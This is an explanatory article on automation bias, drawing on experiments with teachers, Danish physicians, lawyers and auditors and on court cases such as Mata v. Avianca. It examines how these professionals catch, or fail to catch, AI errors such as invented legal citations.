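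Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, with a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it deserved a 2. The researchers told teachers at random that the suggestion came from a colleague or an AI, then asked each teacher for their own mark. They measured the distance between that mark and the deserved one, which they called the grading fairness gap. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3.

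| Suggested mark | Average gap, mark from a colleague | Average gap, mark from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap for harsh marks was 0.30 points larger under the AI label. That is 22% of the gap under the colleague label, but small on a ten-point scale. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, their own marks were on average almost 1.4 points away from the deserved one, although they had the list of correct answers.

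For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise and also compatible with an increase of 0.30 points. However, when Goulas and colleagues analyzed both versions together, the AI label had a significantly different effect on harsh marks than on lenient ones.

These averages don't show how often teachers caught the errors, because the same gap could come from many teachers correcting the mark a little or from some not correcting it at all. How often teachers would override a correct mark is also unknown, because every suggested mark was wrong.

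The task was easier than real marking in one respect, because teachers did not have to work out which answers were correct. But they had little reason to take care over it. Their reward was a donation of half a euro to charity, and half of them finished the survey within about seven minutes. Some may also have felt that one wrong answer revealed a serious misunderstanding and deserved a penalty of more than two points. Carelessness and strictness could explain part of the gap under both labels, but not the difference between the labels, which the researchers assigned at random.

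### Which teachers the AI label affected

The AI label had its clearest effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a postgraduate degree (0.44), those who felt confident with technology (0.49) and humanities teachers (0.53). The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those less confident with technology, and science and mathematics teachers. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the younger, more educated and more confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark.

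This goes beyond the evidence. The figures compare how teachers in a group treated an AI's mark with how similar teachers treated a colleague's mark. A large difference among younger teachers could mean that they deferred more to the AI, or that they were more willing to correct colleagues. Finding a significant effect in one group but not in another also doesn't establish that the groups differ, and the researchers advise caution because some of the confidence intervals overlap, including those for age.

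The public part of the study's registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes a plan to compare the two labels among 600 teachers. It doesn't mention harsh and lenient marks or the subgroups. The researchers may have planned these comparisons elsewhere, but the omission is another reason to treat the subgroup results as leads to follow up. Years of teaching experience, which matter more for judging whether practice helps, did not significantly change the effect of the label.

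### Did harshness make the AI look competent?

The researchers think this happened because teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. After marking, the teachers rated whoever had suggested the mark on five qualities, including ability and responsibility. In a statistical analysis, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for 47%. These add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed each quality separately and the ratings overlap.

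Some of the study's results don't fit this explanation well. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague even when it gave harsh marks, although the difference was smaller than for lenient marks. If they deferred to whoever seemed more competent, they should have deferred more to the colleague.

The statistics have the same problem. The analysis multiplies the label's effect on the ability rating by the relationship between that rating and the gap, and for harsh marks the result was positive. If the AI label lowered the ability rating, a positive result means that teachers who thought the grader more able ended up closer to the deserved mark, which is the opposite of what deferring to a competent grader would produce. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics could in principle have reversed the label's effect on the rating, but this is unlikely because the labels were random.

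The ratings are also hard to interpret because teachers gave them after choosing their mark. Those who had left a harsh mark unchanged may have rated the grader generously to justify that decision. For reasons like this, the researchers call their evidence on the mechanism suggestive. They propose experiments that vary the signs of reliability teachers see, such as the grader's past accuracy.

A different explanation is that the labels changed what teachers thought of the colleague. Teachers rated human graders differently depending on whether they were harsh or lenient, but rated the AI much the same either way. They may have blamed a colleague's harsh mark on a bad mood and felt free to correct it, while assuming that an algorithm applies a fixed rule. If so, harshness reduced the colleague's authority but not the AI's. This is speculative, but it would explain how teachers could think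 less of the AI and still follow it more. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou as saying that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant".

The study had no group that marked the work without a suggestion, so it can't show whether the AI label increased deference or the colleague label reduced it, or how much of the gap would have appeared without a suggested mark. The team has since registered an experiment with such a group. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) compares teachers who see no AI mark with teachers who see one, with or without an explanation. Another registered trial, *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), tests how teachers in an AI training program respond to AI marks of varying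 strictness.

### Danish doctors and a test under two names

The Greek teachers followed an AI more than a colleague, at least when it was harsh, but Danish doctors followed an AI less than a test they knew. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, surveyed 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. Each physician read about six imaginary patients who might have a urinary tract infection, estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated again.

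Some physicians were told that the result came from a dipstick, a paper strip that changes color in urine. Others were told that it came from an AI tool that analyzes a patient's medical records. Both tests were described as giving a positive result for 80% of infected patients and a negative result for 60% of uninfected ones.

The physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, but by only about 11 points after an AI result. In the AI group, 34% of the physicians hardly used the AI, changing their estimate by less than 3 points in most of their cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. The physicians who hardly used the AI were more likely to work in clinics that made little use of technology, such as video consultations. Their age, their familiarity with chatbots and other generative AI, and the quality of their prescribing made no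 clear difference.

The study measured how much weight physicians gave the AI, so it is evidence about whether they gave it too little. It contained no AI errors to catch, because the researchers chose the results at random and the imaginary patients had no true diagnosis.

### A rule that doctors learned for one test

The physicians also interpreted the two results differently. A negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one because it is three times as likely in an uninfected patient as in an infected one (60% against 20%). A positive result is only twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (80% against 40%). The table applies the physicians' average responses to a patient with a 50% chance of infection.

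| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability of infection | 67% | 25% |
| Physicians' estimate with the dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| Physicians' estimate with the AI | 65% | 35% |

Physicians reacted almost exactly as they should have to dipstick results and almost correctly to a positive AI result, but far too weakly to a negative AI result. Those who did use the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as to the dipstick's, but still responded too weakly to its negative results. This also affected treatment, as physicians who had intended to prescribe antibiotics were 38% less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

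Huang and colleagues argue that the physicians had learned a rule for the dipstick but not for the AI. Medical schools teach that a test which rarely misses a disease is good for ruling it out, and doctors learn that this kind of dipstick is such a test. The physicians saw the same accuracy figures for the AI but didn't apply the same reasoning. Those who used the AI trusted its positive results, so a general distrust of AI wouldn't explain this pattern.

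If this is right, professional training can produce very good judgment about one instrument that doesn't transfer to another, equally accurate one. But the study didn't vary what the physicians had learned, and they also use dipsticks regularly, so the skill could come from practice as much as from teaching. The researchers also didn't try teaching an equivalent rule for the AI.

The physicians may have been right to give the AI less weight than the dipstick, even though the accuracy figures were the same. The AI drew on medical records, and each case description already listed the patient's other illnesses and prescriptions, so the physicians already had some of the AI's information. The dipstick added a new measurement.

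The second part of the survey makes it doubtful that the physicians were reasoning this way. They saw an AI result and a dipstick result together for three more patients. The researchers told one group, and reminded it on every screen, that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account. They calculated that this group should have changed its estimates by about 7 points less than a group whose two results were independent, but the two groups changed theirs by almost the same amount. The physicians neglected the overlap between sources, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did, even though the researchers had pointed it out.

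The cases were hypothetical, but physicians' responses seem to reflect real habits. Those who prescribed more antibiotics in the survey tended to work in clinics that prescribed more for similar patients. In *AI adoption in primary care*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2025) registered their main comparison in advance, predicting that physicians would respond differently to the AI and the dipstick. In that plan, they listed the comparison of positive and negative results as a further analysis, so the evidence for a learned rule is somewhat weaker than the evidence that physicians discount the AI.

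### Why the AI label can raise or lower trust

The Greek and Danish experiments both varied the name attached to the same information, and the AI label had opposite effects. One likely reason is that the AI was compared with a different source in each experiment. Teachers know that colleagues make mistakes, so they may give a harsh mark no less weight when it comes from an AI instead of a colleague. Danish doctors know the dipstick well, and an unfamiliar AI compares badly with it.

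It may also matter whether people form their own judgment before seeing the AI's. The teachers saw the suggested mark before they chose their own, while the Danish physicians had to commit to an estimate before they saw the result. People who have already stated an opinion may be slower to give it up, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment perhaps were. The physicians who followed the false patient labels had no earlier opinion to defend, because the AI's label was all they knew about each patient. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same professionals the same AI advice, sometimes before and sometimes after they recorded their own judgment.

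## Lawyers and AI-invented citations

A lawyer can often disprove an invented citation with a single search, whereas physicians had to compare recoveries across dozens of patients to disprove the AI's false label. American and British courts follow earlier decisions, so lawyers learn early to find and read those decisions before relying on them. They also learn to attack whatever the other side files, and their clients pay them to do it. Courts keep receiving citations to cases that an AI made up, even though few professions have better evidence to check against or a stronger motive to use it than lawyers do.

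### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had about 30 years' experience, all of it in state courts. The judge describes what happened next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023).

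Schwartz's firm subscribed to a legal database with limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was a kind of search engine. He asked it to argue that an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. When he then asked for supporting cases, ChatGPT made some up.

Schwartz could not practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the response and filed it on March 1. LoDuca had checked the style but had not read any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of them, and listed seven. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but withdrew nothing, and later testified that he had thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to get.

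Judge Kevin Castel looked for the cases himself, couldn't find several of them, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got extra time by telling the court that he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. On April 25 they filed documents that included excerpts from six decisions ChatGPT had invented. Castel called the legal analysis in one of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, "gibberish". The decision began with a claim over a man's death and switched to a claim by a passenger who couldn't board an overbooked flight.

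The lawyers admitted that the cases were fake on May 25, after Castel threatened sanctions. In June he fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented opinion. He noted that things would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth in March or April.

LoDuca never checked the citations because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Schwartz searched for *Varghese*, found nothing, and stood by the citation anyway, although Castel could not tell whether he searched before the first filing or only before the second. This looks like strong automation bias, since he had seen contradicting evidence, but by late April he may have been hiding an error he already suspected. Castel didn't believe all of Schwartz's testimony and found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith.

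### When a search finds nothing

Schwartz could explain away the failed search because he knew that his database was incomplete. Incomplete databases also cause problems for software that checks citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested AI systems on excerpts from legal briefs, some containing planted errors, in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). A lookup in CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions, failed to find 132 of the genuine citations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of these as errors, while OpenAI's GPT-5, which often went on to look elsewhere, flagged 25%.

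Checking a citation therefore takes minutes only for someone with access to a good database. In Canada a free public service covers the courts much more completely, and a tribunal there said checking whether a case exists takes "a simple search". Many Americans who represent themselves have no such service and don't know that AI can invent cases.

However, a lawyer who can't find a case doesn't have to decide whether it exists, and can usually just leave it out of the brief. Wrongly rejecting a genuine citation loses the client one supporting case, whereas filing an invented one can get the lawyer fined and damage the court's trust. A high false override rate is therefore acceptable, and a simple rule against citing any case the lawyer hasn't read in full would have prevented the trouble in *Mata*.

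### What the case count shows

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about hallucinations, or false material that an AI makes up. It contained 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted the cases in more detail on October 12, when the total was 2,184. Of the 1,492 American cases, 885 involved self-represented people and 587 involved lawyers. American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

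The worldwide quarterly total has fallen during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models. The latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions, which often come months after the faulty filing. In June, Liu and colleagues reported that the number of such filings was growing steadily. That was true from year to year, but the fall within 2026 may also be real.

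Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, with an exception for some judicial decisions where AI use is only suspected. The database therefore leaves out errors that authors caught before filing, errors that nobody ever caught, and errors that an opponent pointed out but the judge never mentioned. If lawyers draft N filings with invented material, catch a share c of them before filing, and courts expose a share d of the rest, the number of cases in the database is

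N × (1 − c) × d.

The 587 American cases don't show how often lawyers catch AI errors, because they include only the faulty filings that were exposed. Lawyers could have drafted 1,174 faulty filings and caught half of them, with all the rest exposed. They could also have drafted 58,700 and caught 90%, with only a tenth of the rest exposed. Both would produce 587 cases. The database contains more self-represented people than lawyers, but that doesn't show that lawyers are better at catching errors, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group made.

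Charlotin told NPR in July 2025 that he suspected there were many more cases than he had found (MPR News, 2025). He now thinks that hallucinations are not a major problem, telling Robert, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered." He may be right about both, since his count could miss many cases and the total could still be small compared with all the work courts do.

### Who catches the errors

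In *Mata*, the opposing lawyers exposed the invented cases within two weeks. No one seems to have counted how often the author, a supervisor, an opponent or the court is the first to find such an error. The database can't provide that count because it includes only cases in which the author and any supervisor missed the error or let it through. Liu and colleagues point out that when authors don't check their citations, opponents, law clerks and judges have to do it. Some lawyers have told courts that they lacked the time to check.

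Judges have made the same mistake. In 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce ruling because the trial judge had relied on two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the wife pointed out the problem on appeal. That July, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a decision in a shareholder lawsuit after a defense lawyer reported false quotations and misdescribed cases. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order after the state's lawyers complained that it named people who weren't in the case and quoted words that weren't in the law. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025, each federal judge said that a member of his staff had used AI and that the draft had gone out before the usual review.

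In all three cases, one of the parties found the errors. A party that loses a ruling has a strong reason to read it closely and doesn't share its author's assumptions. This makes adversarial checking more independent than a colleague's signature or a second pilot reading the same screen. But it only works if the opponent is capable. Someone without a lawyer may not be able to check the other side's citations, and in many debt cases the debtor never responds.

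Opposing lawyers also have little reason to look for errors that don't affect the outcome. Liu and colleagues ran their AI checker on briefs that lawyers had filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and found more than ten citation mistakes that those lawyers had missed.

### Real cases that don't support the point

An invented case gets through mainly because nobody looked it up. Other errors can be missed even when someone checks, and Hicks describes what would expose each kind. The last column adds the most likely reason each kind gets through.

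| Error | What exposes it | Why it gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Looking up the citation | Nobody checked |
| A later court overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a decision | Nobody checked |
| The case exists but doesn't support the point | Reading the case carefully | Nobody read it, or the reader misunderstood it |
| The argument gives up a point the client needed | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | The reader didn't see the problem |

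A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking legal research tools whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. Such a tool might give a plausible answer and cite a real case but misstate its contents. A search would confirm that the case exists, which could make the false description more convincing.

In the best-known test of such tools, from 2024, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2025) examined commercial products that retrieve legal documents before answering. The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models in an earlier study. These figures include wrong answers and answers whose sources don't support them, as well as invented cases. The companies have since updated their products, so the rates are probably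 out of date, but errors still occur. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared, apparently after August 2025, with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).

Liu and colleagues provide newer figures for ordinary chatbots. They gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that didn't match a real case fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with an early version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Later models may do better. Even a low rate matters in a long document. If each citation has an independent probability q of being invented, the probability that a brief with n citations contains at least one invented case is

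1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 22% chance of containing at least one invented citation at GPT-4o's rate and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's. Invented citations probably cluster in the same documents, so fewer briefs would be affected. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less familiar ones, so a lawyer has more to look up and is less likely to notice a fake from memory.

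A chatbot's stated confidence is a poor guide to which answers need checking. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave 19 wrong answers with a confidence of 9 or 10, Perplexity gave nine and ChatGPT gave four. The researchers had told the chatbots to answer like a supreme court judge, which may have made them sound more confident. Accuracy was much lower on problems about a law that India changed in 2018 than on problems about long-settled rules of contract formation. A wrong answer based on the old law could easily seem familiar to a lawyer who learned that law.

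AI can help with checking, but it produces many false alarms. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 with search tools found 84% of the planted errors, including 83% of the misdescribed cases, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, running in the company's coding agent, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its flags were correct. Half of the excerpts in the full collection contained a planted error. Errors are probably rarer in ordinary briefs, so a larger share of flags would be false alarms. A lawyer can rule out a false alarm by opening the case, but may stop looking after many of them.

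### Experiments with law students

Several controlled experiments have measured the quality and speed of legal work done with AI, but not how many AI errors people caught. In the first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), law students did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. The AI made them much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

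Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, came closer to measuring errors. They trained 127 law students to use AI and gave them six assignments typical of a junior lawyer. Each student did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons before it answers, and two with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources. Graders didn't know which tool a student had used. Both tools improved the quality of four of the six assignments. The work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, and the work done with Vincent AI contained 3 (LawNext, 2025). Students' work contained no more hallucinations with Vincent AI than without AI.

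If everyone finished, students completed about 254 assignments with each tool, so few hallucinations remained in their work. But we can't calculate a catch rate from these totals without knowing how many hallucinations the tools produced. The students may have caught most of o1-preview's errors, or the tool may have made few. Vincent AI's lower total could mean that it made fewer errors or that its links to sources made them easier to catch.

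A more recent experiment suggests that reviewing an AI's suggestions in a hurry can make good work worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes how Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz had about 100 law students summarize an unfamiliar area of law, half of them with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the students then wrote a memo applying the law to a new case without AI. Those who had used AI for the summary wrote better memos, although the researchers had expected the AI to weaken their understanding. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise this memo with Gemini, and many of the memos got slightly worse.

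The students had just written these memos themselves, so they could compare Gemini's suggestions with their own answers, much like the radiologists who gave up a correct reading after seeing a wrong AI suggestion. AI also tended to pull the strongest students' work down toward the average while improving the weakest students' work. The experiment doesn't show whether students accepted false statements of law or just weaker writing, and they may have been tired by then.

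How the AI presents its help also seems to matter. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI that highlighted important passages cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time and didn't improve quality. In the paper's own trial, an AI system that provided highlights and citations made reviewers faster and more accurate on debt cases in which a court may rule for the creditor because the debtor hasn't responded. This fits the evidence from pilots that people do better when a machine shows them where the problem is than when it tells them what to do. Such help is especially useful in these debt cases because no opponent is there to catch the reviewer's mistakes.

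The results of these experiments don't include separate rates for how often participants rejected false statements and true ones. Most of the participants were students, so the results also can't show whether years of practice help. Schwartz relied on invented citations despite three decades of experience, but his case alone is weak evidence about lawyers in general.

### Do sanctions teach lawyers to check?

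In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity around *Mata* to "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, calls that assumption naive. But many more lawyers now use AI, so the growing number of cases doesn't prove that sanctions have no effect.

Sanctions are poor feedback because they are slow and reach only people who are caught. In *Mata*, the fine came almost four months after the filing. At GPT-4o's rate, a lawyer who checked nothing would still file about four briefs out of five without an invented case, and might hear no complaint about some of the others. As in the wicked environments that Hogarth and colleagues describe, this lawyer would learn from experience that checking is unnecessary. Penalties are also usually modest. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers led to a professional sanction,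 and that the median payment, where there was one, was $3,000.

Lawyers don't always check properly even after being caught. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for an American campaign group, caught citing fake cases, filed a corrected brief that contained more of them. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his brief were false. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. In an Oregon case that ended in penalties and fees of about $110,000, the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they supposedly supported.

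These lawyers treated the error as a matter of wording, when in fact they had no support for their argument. Several judges have said that they would have imposed lighter penalties if the lawyers had admitted the error promptly. Rewarding honesty is sensible, but it may unintentionally have focused lawyers on how to behave after getting caught rather than on how to recognize a misdescribed case.

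Coming across fake citations firsthand may be more effective. John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students, 82% of whom knew that submitting invented cases could be punished as contempt of court. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated how often they checked at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. But these ratings are self-reported, and the survey can't show which came first, because people who check more will also find more fakes.

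Some courts now require checking more explicitly. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, Florida now requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and that they cite them accurately, and California and Texas are considering similar measures. These rules should work well against invented cases, because looking up a citation takes little skill. They will probably work less well against misdescribed ones, since a lawyer can skim a case and sincerely certify a wrong description.

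In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) argues that New York's court rules demand careful review but substitute process for evidence. The paper proposes shared error measures and regularly updated tests of legal AI. Law firms could begin by recording every false citation their staff find in their own drafts before filing, and the tool that produced it. They would then learn about errors in days instead of months, and would have some of the figures that Charlotin's database can't provide.

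## Auditors and professional skepticism

Unlike lawyers, whose clients pay them to attack the other side's filings, auditors are paid by the company whose accounts they check, and its managers usually hope they will find nothing wrong. Auditing standards therefore require skepticism. The international standard ISA 200 defines professional skepticism as an attitude that includes a questioning mind, alertness to signs of misstatement (an error or fraud in the accounts) and a critical assessment of the evidence. The American standard AS 1000, which applies to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2024, has a similar definition, but it extends the critical assessment to all information related to the audit and requires auditors to consider their own possible bias as well as that of the client's managers.

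An AI's output is information related to the audit, so an auditor who accepts it without reading it breaches the duty of professional skepticism as written. But that duty developed to deal with managers who might have reasons to make their figures look better. Doubting a manager is different from doubting a tool the auditor's own firm supplied, and an auditor sometimes has to choose which to believe.

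### How auditors learn to doubt

New auditors learn most of their skepticism on the job, while studying for professional exams. A junior compares entries in the client's ledger with invoices, bank statements and letters from customers, then records the work in a file. A senior colleague reads the file and sends back questions, often within days. Independent evidence is plentiful for items such as cash and unpaid bills. But the junior learns only whether the file convinced the senior, who has seen much the same evidence and may share the junior's mistake.

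An auditor learns of a missed misstatement only if something later exposes it, such as a whistleblower or a bankruptcy. Many probably never surface, though nobody can count them. Feedback is worst for estimates, such as how much a bank will lose on its loans. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, a draft study of auditors, notes that complex estimates have no objectively correct answer and that auditors rarely get timely feedback on them. Even if the loans go bad, the original estimate may have been reasonable.

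The draft also cites research by Griffith and others on how auditors cope with this uncertainty. Auditors prefer to verify the components of an estimate one by one, which makes them more likely to overlook or explain away conflicting evidence. This tendency fits the prediction that auditors will be better at comparing an AI's figures with the ledger than at questioning a persuasive explanation for them.

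Regulators inspect too few finished audits, and too late, to teach individual auditors much. In the United States, inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years, and examine a sample of audits each time. In Britain, according to the blog Ciferi, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) inspected 14 audits by the firm BDO in its 2025 round. Half needed no more than limited improvements, and four needed significant ones. If inspectors chose one audit in 50, an auditor who worked on five a year could expect to have one inspected every ten years.

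Inspectors also judge whether the file contains enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The grade they give doesn't establish whether the accounts were right.

### Marked down for finding nothing

Auditors get feedback from their supervisors much sooner than from inspectors, but supervisors can teach the wrong lesson. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) had supervisors evaluate a staff member who had investigated an inconsistency in the evidence. The staff member reasoned and acted the same way in both versions of the case, but the investigation uncovered a misstatement in one and an innocent explanation in the other.

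Supervisors rated an audit staff member significantly lower when an investigation found nothing, even though the suspicion behind it had been appropriate. Researchers call this the outcome effect. According to a summary by the accountants' federation IFAC, the effect persisted when the staff member had kept the supervisor informed throughout, and even when the supervisor had approved the investigation.

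Over many audits, results are evidence of judgment when the supervisor can't see how each decision was made, because an auditor with good instincts should find more misstatements. Here the supervisors knew exactly what the staff member had done and why, so they could learn from the outcome only whether the staff member had been lucky.

Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) replicated the result. They suspected that budgets were part of the cause, because extra testing usually takes more hours than the firm has planned. Their attempt to reduce the outcome effect failed.

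The effect should be especially discouraging when auditors check a good machine, because almost every check will find nothing. Suppose that a staff member gains R in a supervisor's esteem by finding an error and loses P by checking in vain, and that a check finds an error with probability p. Checking improves the staff member's standing only if

R / P > (1 − p) / p.

If one check in five finds an error, auditors gain from checking only when the reward for finding an error is more than four times the penalty for a check that finds nothing. If one in 100 does, the reward has to be more than 99 times the penalty. Auditors have other reasons to check, including conscience and the fear of missing something serious, but the pressure against checking grows as the AI makes fewer errors.

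Rewarding auditors for fruitless checks can backfire. An NC State article (2021) reports three experiments by Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Schaefer. Auditors who were rewarded for justified skepticism that had found no misstatement became less skeptical on later tasks, even where there were red flags. The researchers think that the reward came as a pleasant surprise, and that the auditors then didn't want to risk what they had gained on another costly investigation that might end badly. If that explanation is right, a firm would do better to credit justified checks so routinely that nobody is surprised than to give occasional bonuses.

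### Doubting the machine and believing the client

Most research on automation bias examines whether people trust machines too much. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) is a study of auditors whose firm's AI contradicted the client. The figures here come from an earlier draft of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*.

The participants were 170 auditors from the four largest firms, with an average of four years' experience. Each led the audit of a fictional bank. The audit firm's own analysis suggested that the bank had set aside too little for bad loans and overstated its earnings by $28 million. The dispute was about the value of the property securing the loans. The bank's managers were confident in their method and preferred not to change the amount set aside.

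The researchers told half of the auditors that their firm's analysis came from its human valuation specialists, and the other half that it came from the firm's AI system. The analysis and the description of its accuracy were identical for both groups. The researchers also varied how the bank updated property values. In one version, the bank used a uniform method based on market data, and in the other it relied on the judgment of its loan officers. The auditors then proposed a correction to the bank's figure.

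| How the bank valued the property | Average correction, evidence from human specialists | Average correction, evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform method, market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Loan officers' judgment | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank used the uniform method, auditors who received the AI's evidence proposed 40% of the full $28 million correction, compared with 71% for those who received the human specialists' evidence. When the bank relied on its loan officers, the source of the evidence made no significant difference.

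The uniform method was no less open to bias, even though it looked rigorous. The bank had used only the two most aggressive of the three property price indices that the audit firm examined. Auditors rated the bank's evidence as better when the method was uniform, whether the opposing analysis came from people or AI, but only those with the AI's analysis therefore proposed significantly smaller corrections. Both groups agreed about equally that their firm considered its source credible, so the auditors with the AI's analysis hadn't misunderstood the firm's position.

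These auditors reduced their corrections because the analysis was attributed to an AI. Nothing in the case suggested that the AI was wrong, while the choice of indices was a reason to suspect the bank. Their skepticism doesn't show skill at catching errors, which means rejecting wrong outputs more often than right ones. They underweighted the AI, as radiologists did with chest X-rays, and an auditor who rejects sound evidence against a client leaves the client's error in the accounts.

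The estimate has no certain answer, so the auditors with human specialists could have trusted them too much. The result is also weaker when it includes 29 auditors whom the researchers excluded for misremembering the source of the analysis or the bank's method. With them, the evidence that the bank's method changed the effect of the AI label is no longer statistically significant. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit.

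Newer research suggests the problem persists. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes experiments with highly experienced auditors, who ranked analytical thinking among their strongest skills and advanced data analysis and IT among their weakest. Those who discounted good AI-supported advice were more willing to accept a client's aggressive estimates. The researchers also had auditors write about the importance of their skills, a kind of exercise that Moone (2026), in *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, presents as a way to make auditors more receptive to AI-supported advice. If a few minutes of such writing can change how much weight auditors give the advice, some of their original doubt had little to do with the advice itself.

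Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford found that auditors' reliance on an algorithm's estimates depended partly on how their firm described the algorithm's ability to adapt, according to the Gies College of Business (2025).

### Trusting tools that someone else built

Auditors sometimes make the opposite mistake. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports on tests that search a client's data for signs of fraud. Auditors who had inherited such a test were less skeptical than those who had developed one themselves. Explaining how colleagues had developed the test helped substantially, though not as much as taking part in developing it. This remedy is easy to apply to an ordinary data test but will be harder to apply to a language model, because even the model's developers can't fully explain how it arrives at a particular answer.

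In another experiment, 84 auditors judged whether a client's valuation of a business unit was reasonable. Those who thought their tools were sophisticated leaned further toward the answer they believed their supervisors wanted, according to Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*. One researcher recruited the participants through a professional network, so they may not be typical of auditors.

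The same explanation may account for both these results and those of Commerford and colleagues. An auditor who accepts AI output that contradicts a client faces an argument with the client and probably more work, whereas a sophisticated tool can make a convenient answer easier to defend. Auditors may therefore give too little weight to output that causes trouble and too much to output that avoids it. This is a guess based on experiments that used different tools and tasks. A direct test would use the same AI throughout, with output that supports the client in some cases and contradicts the client in others.

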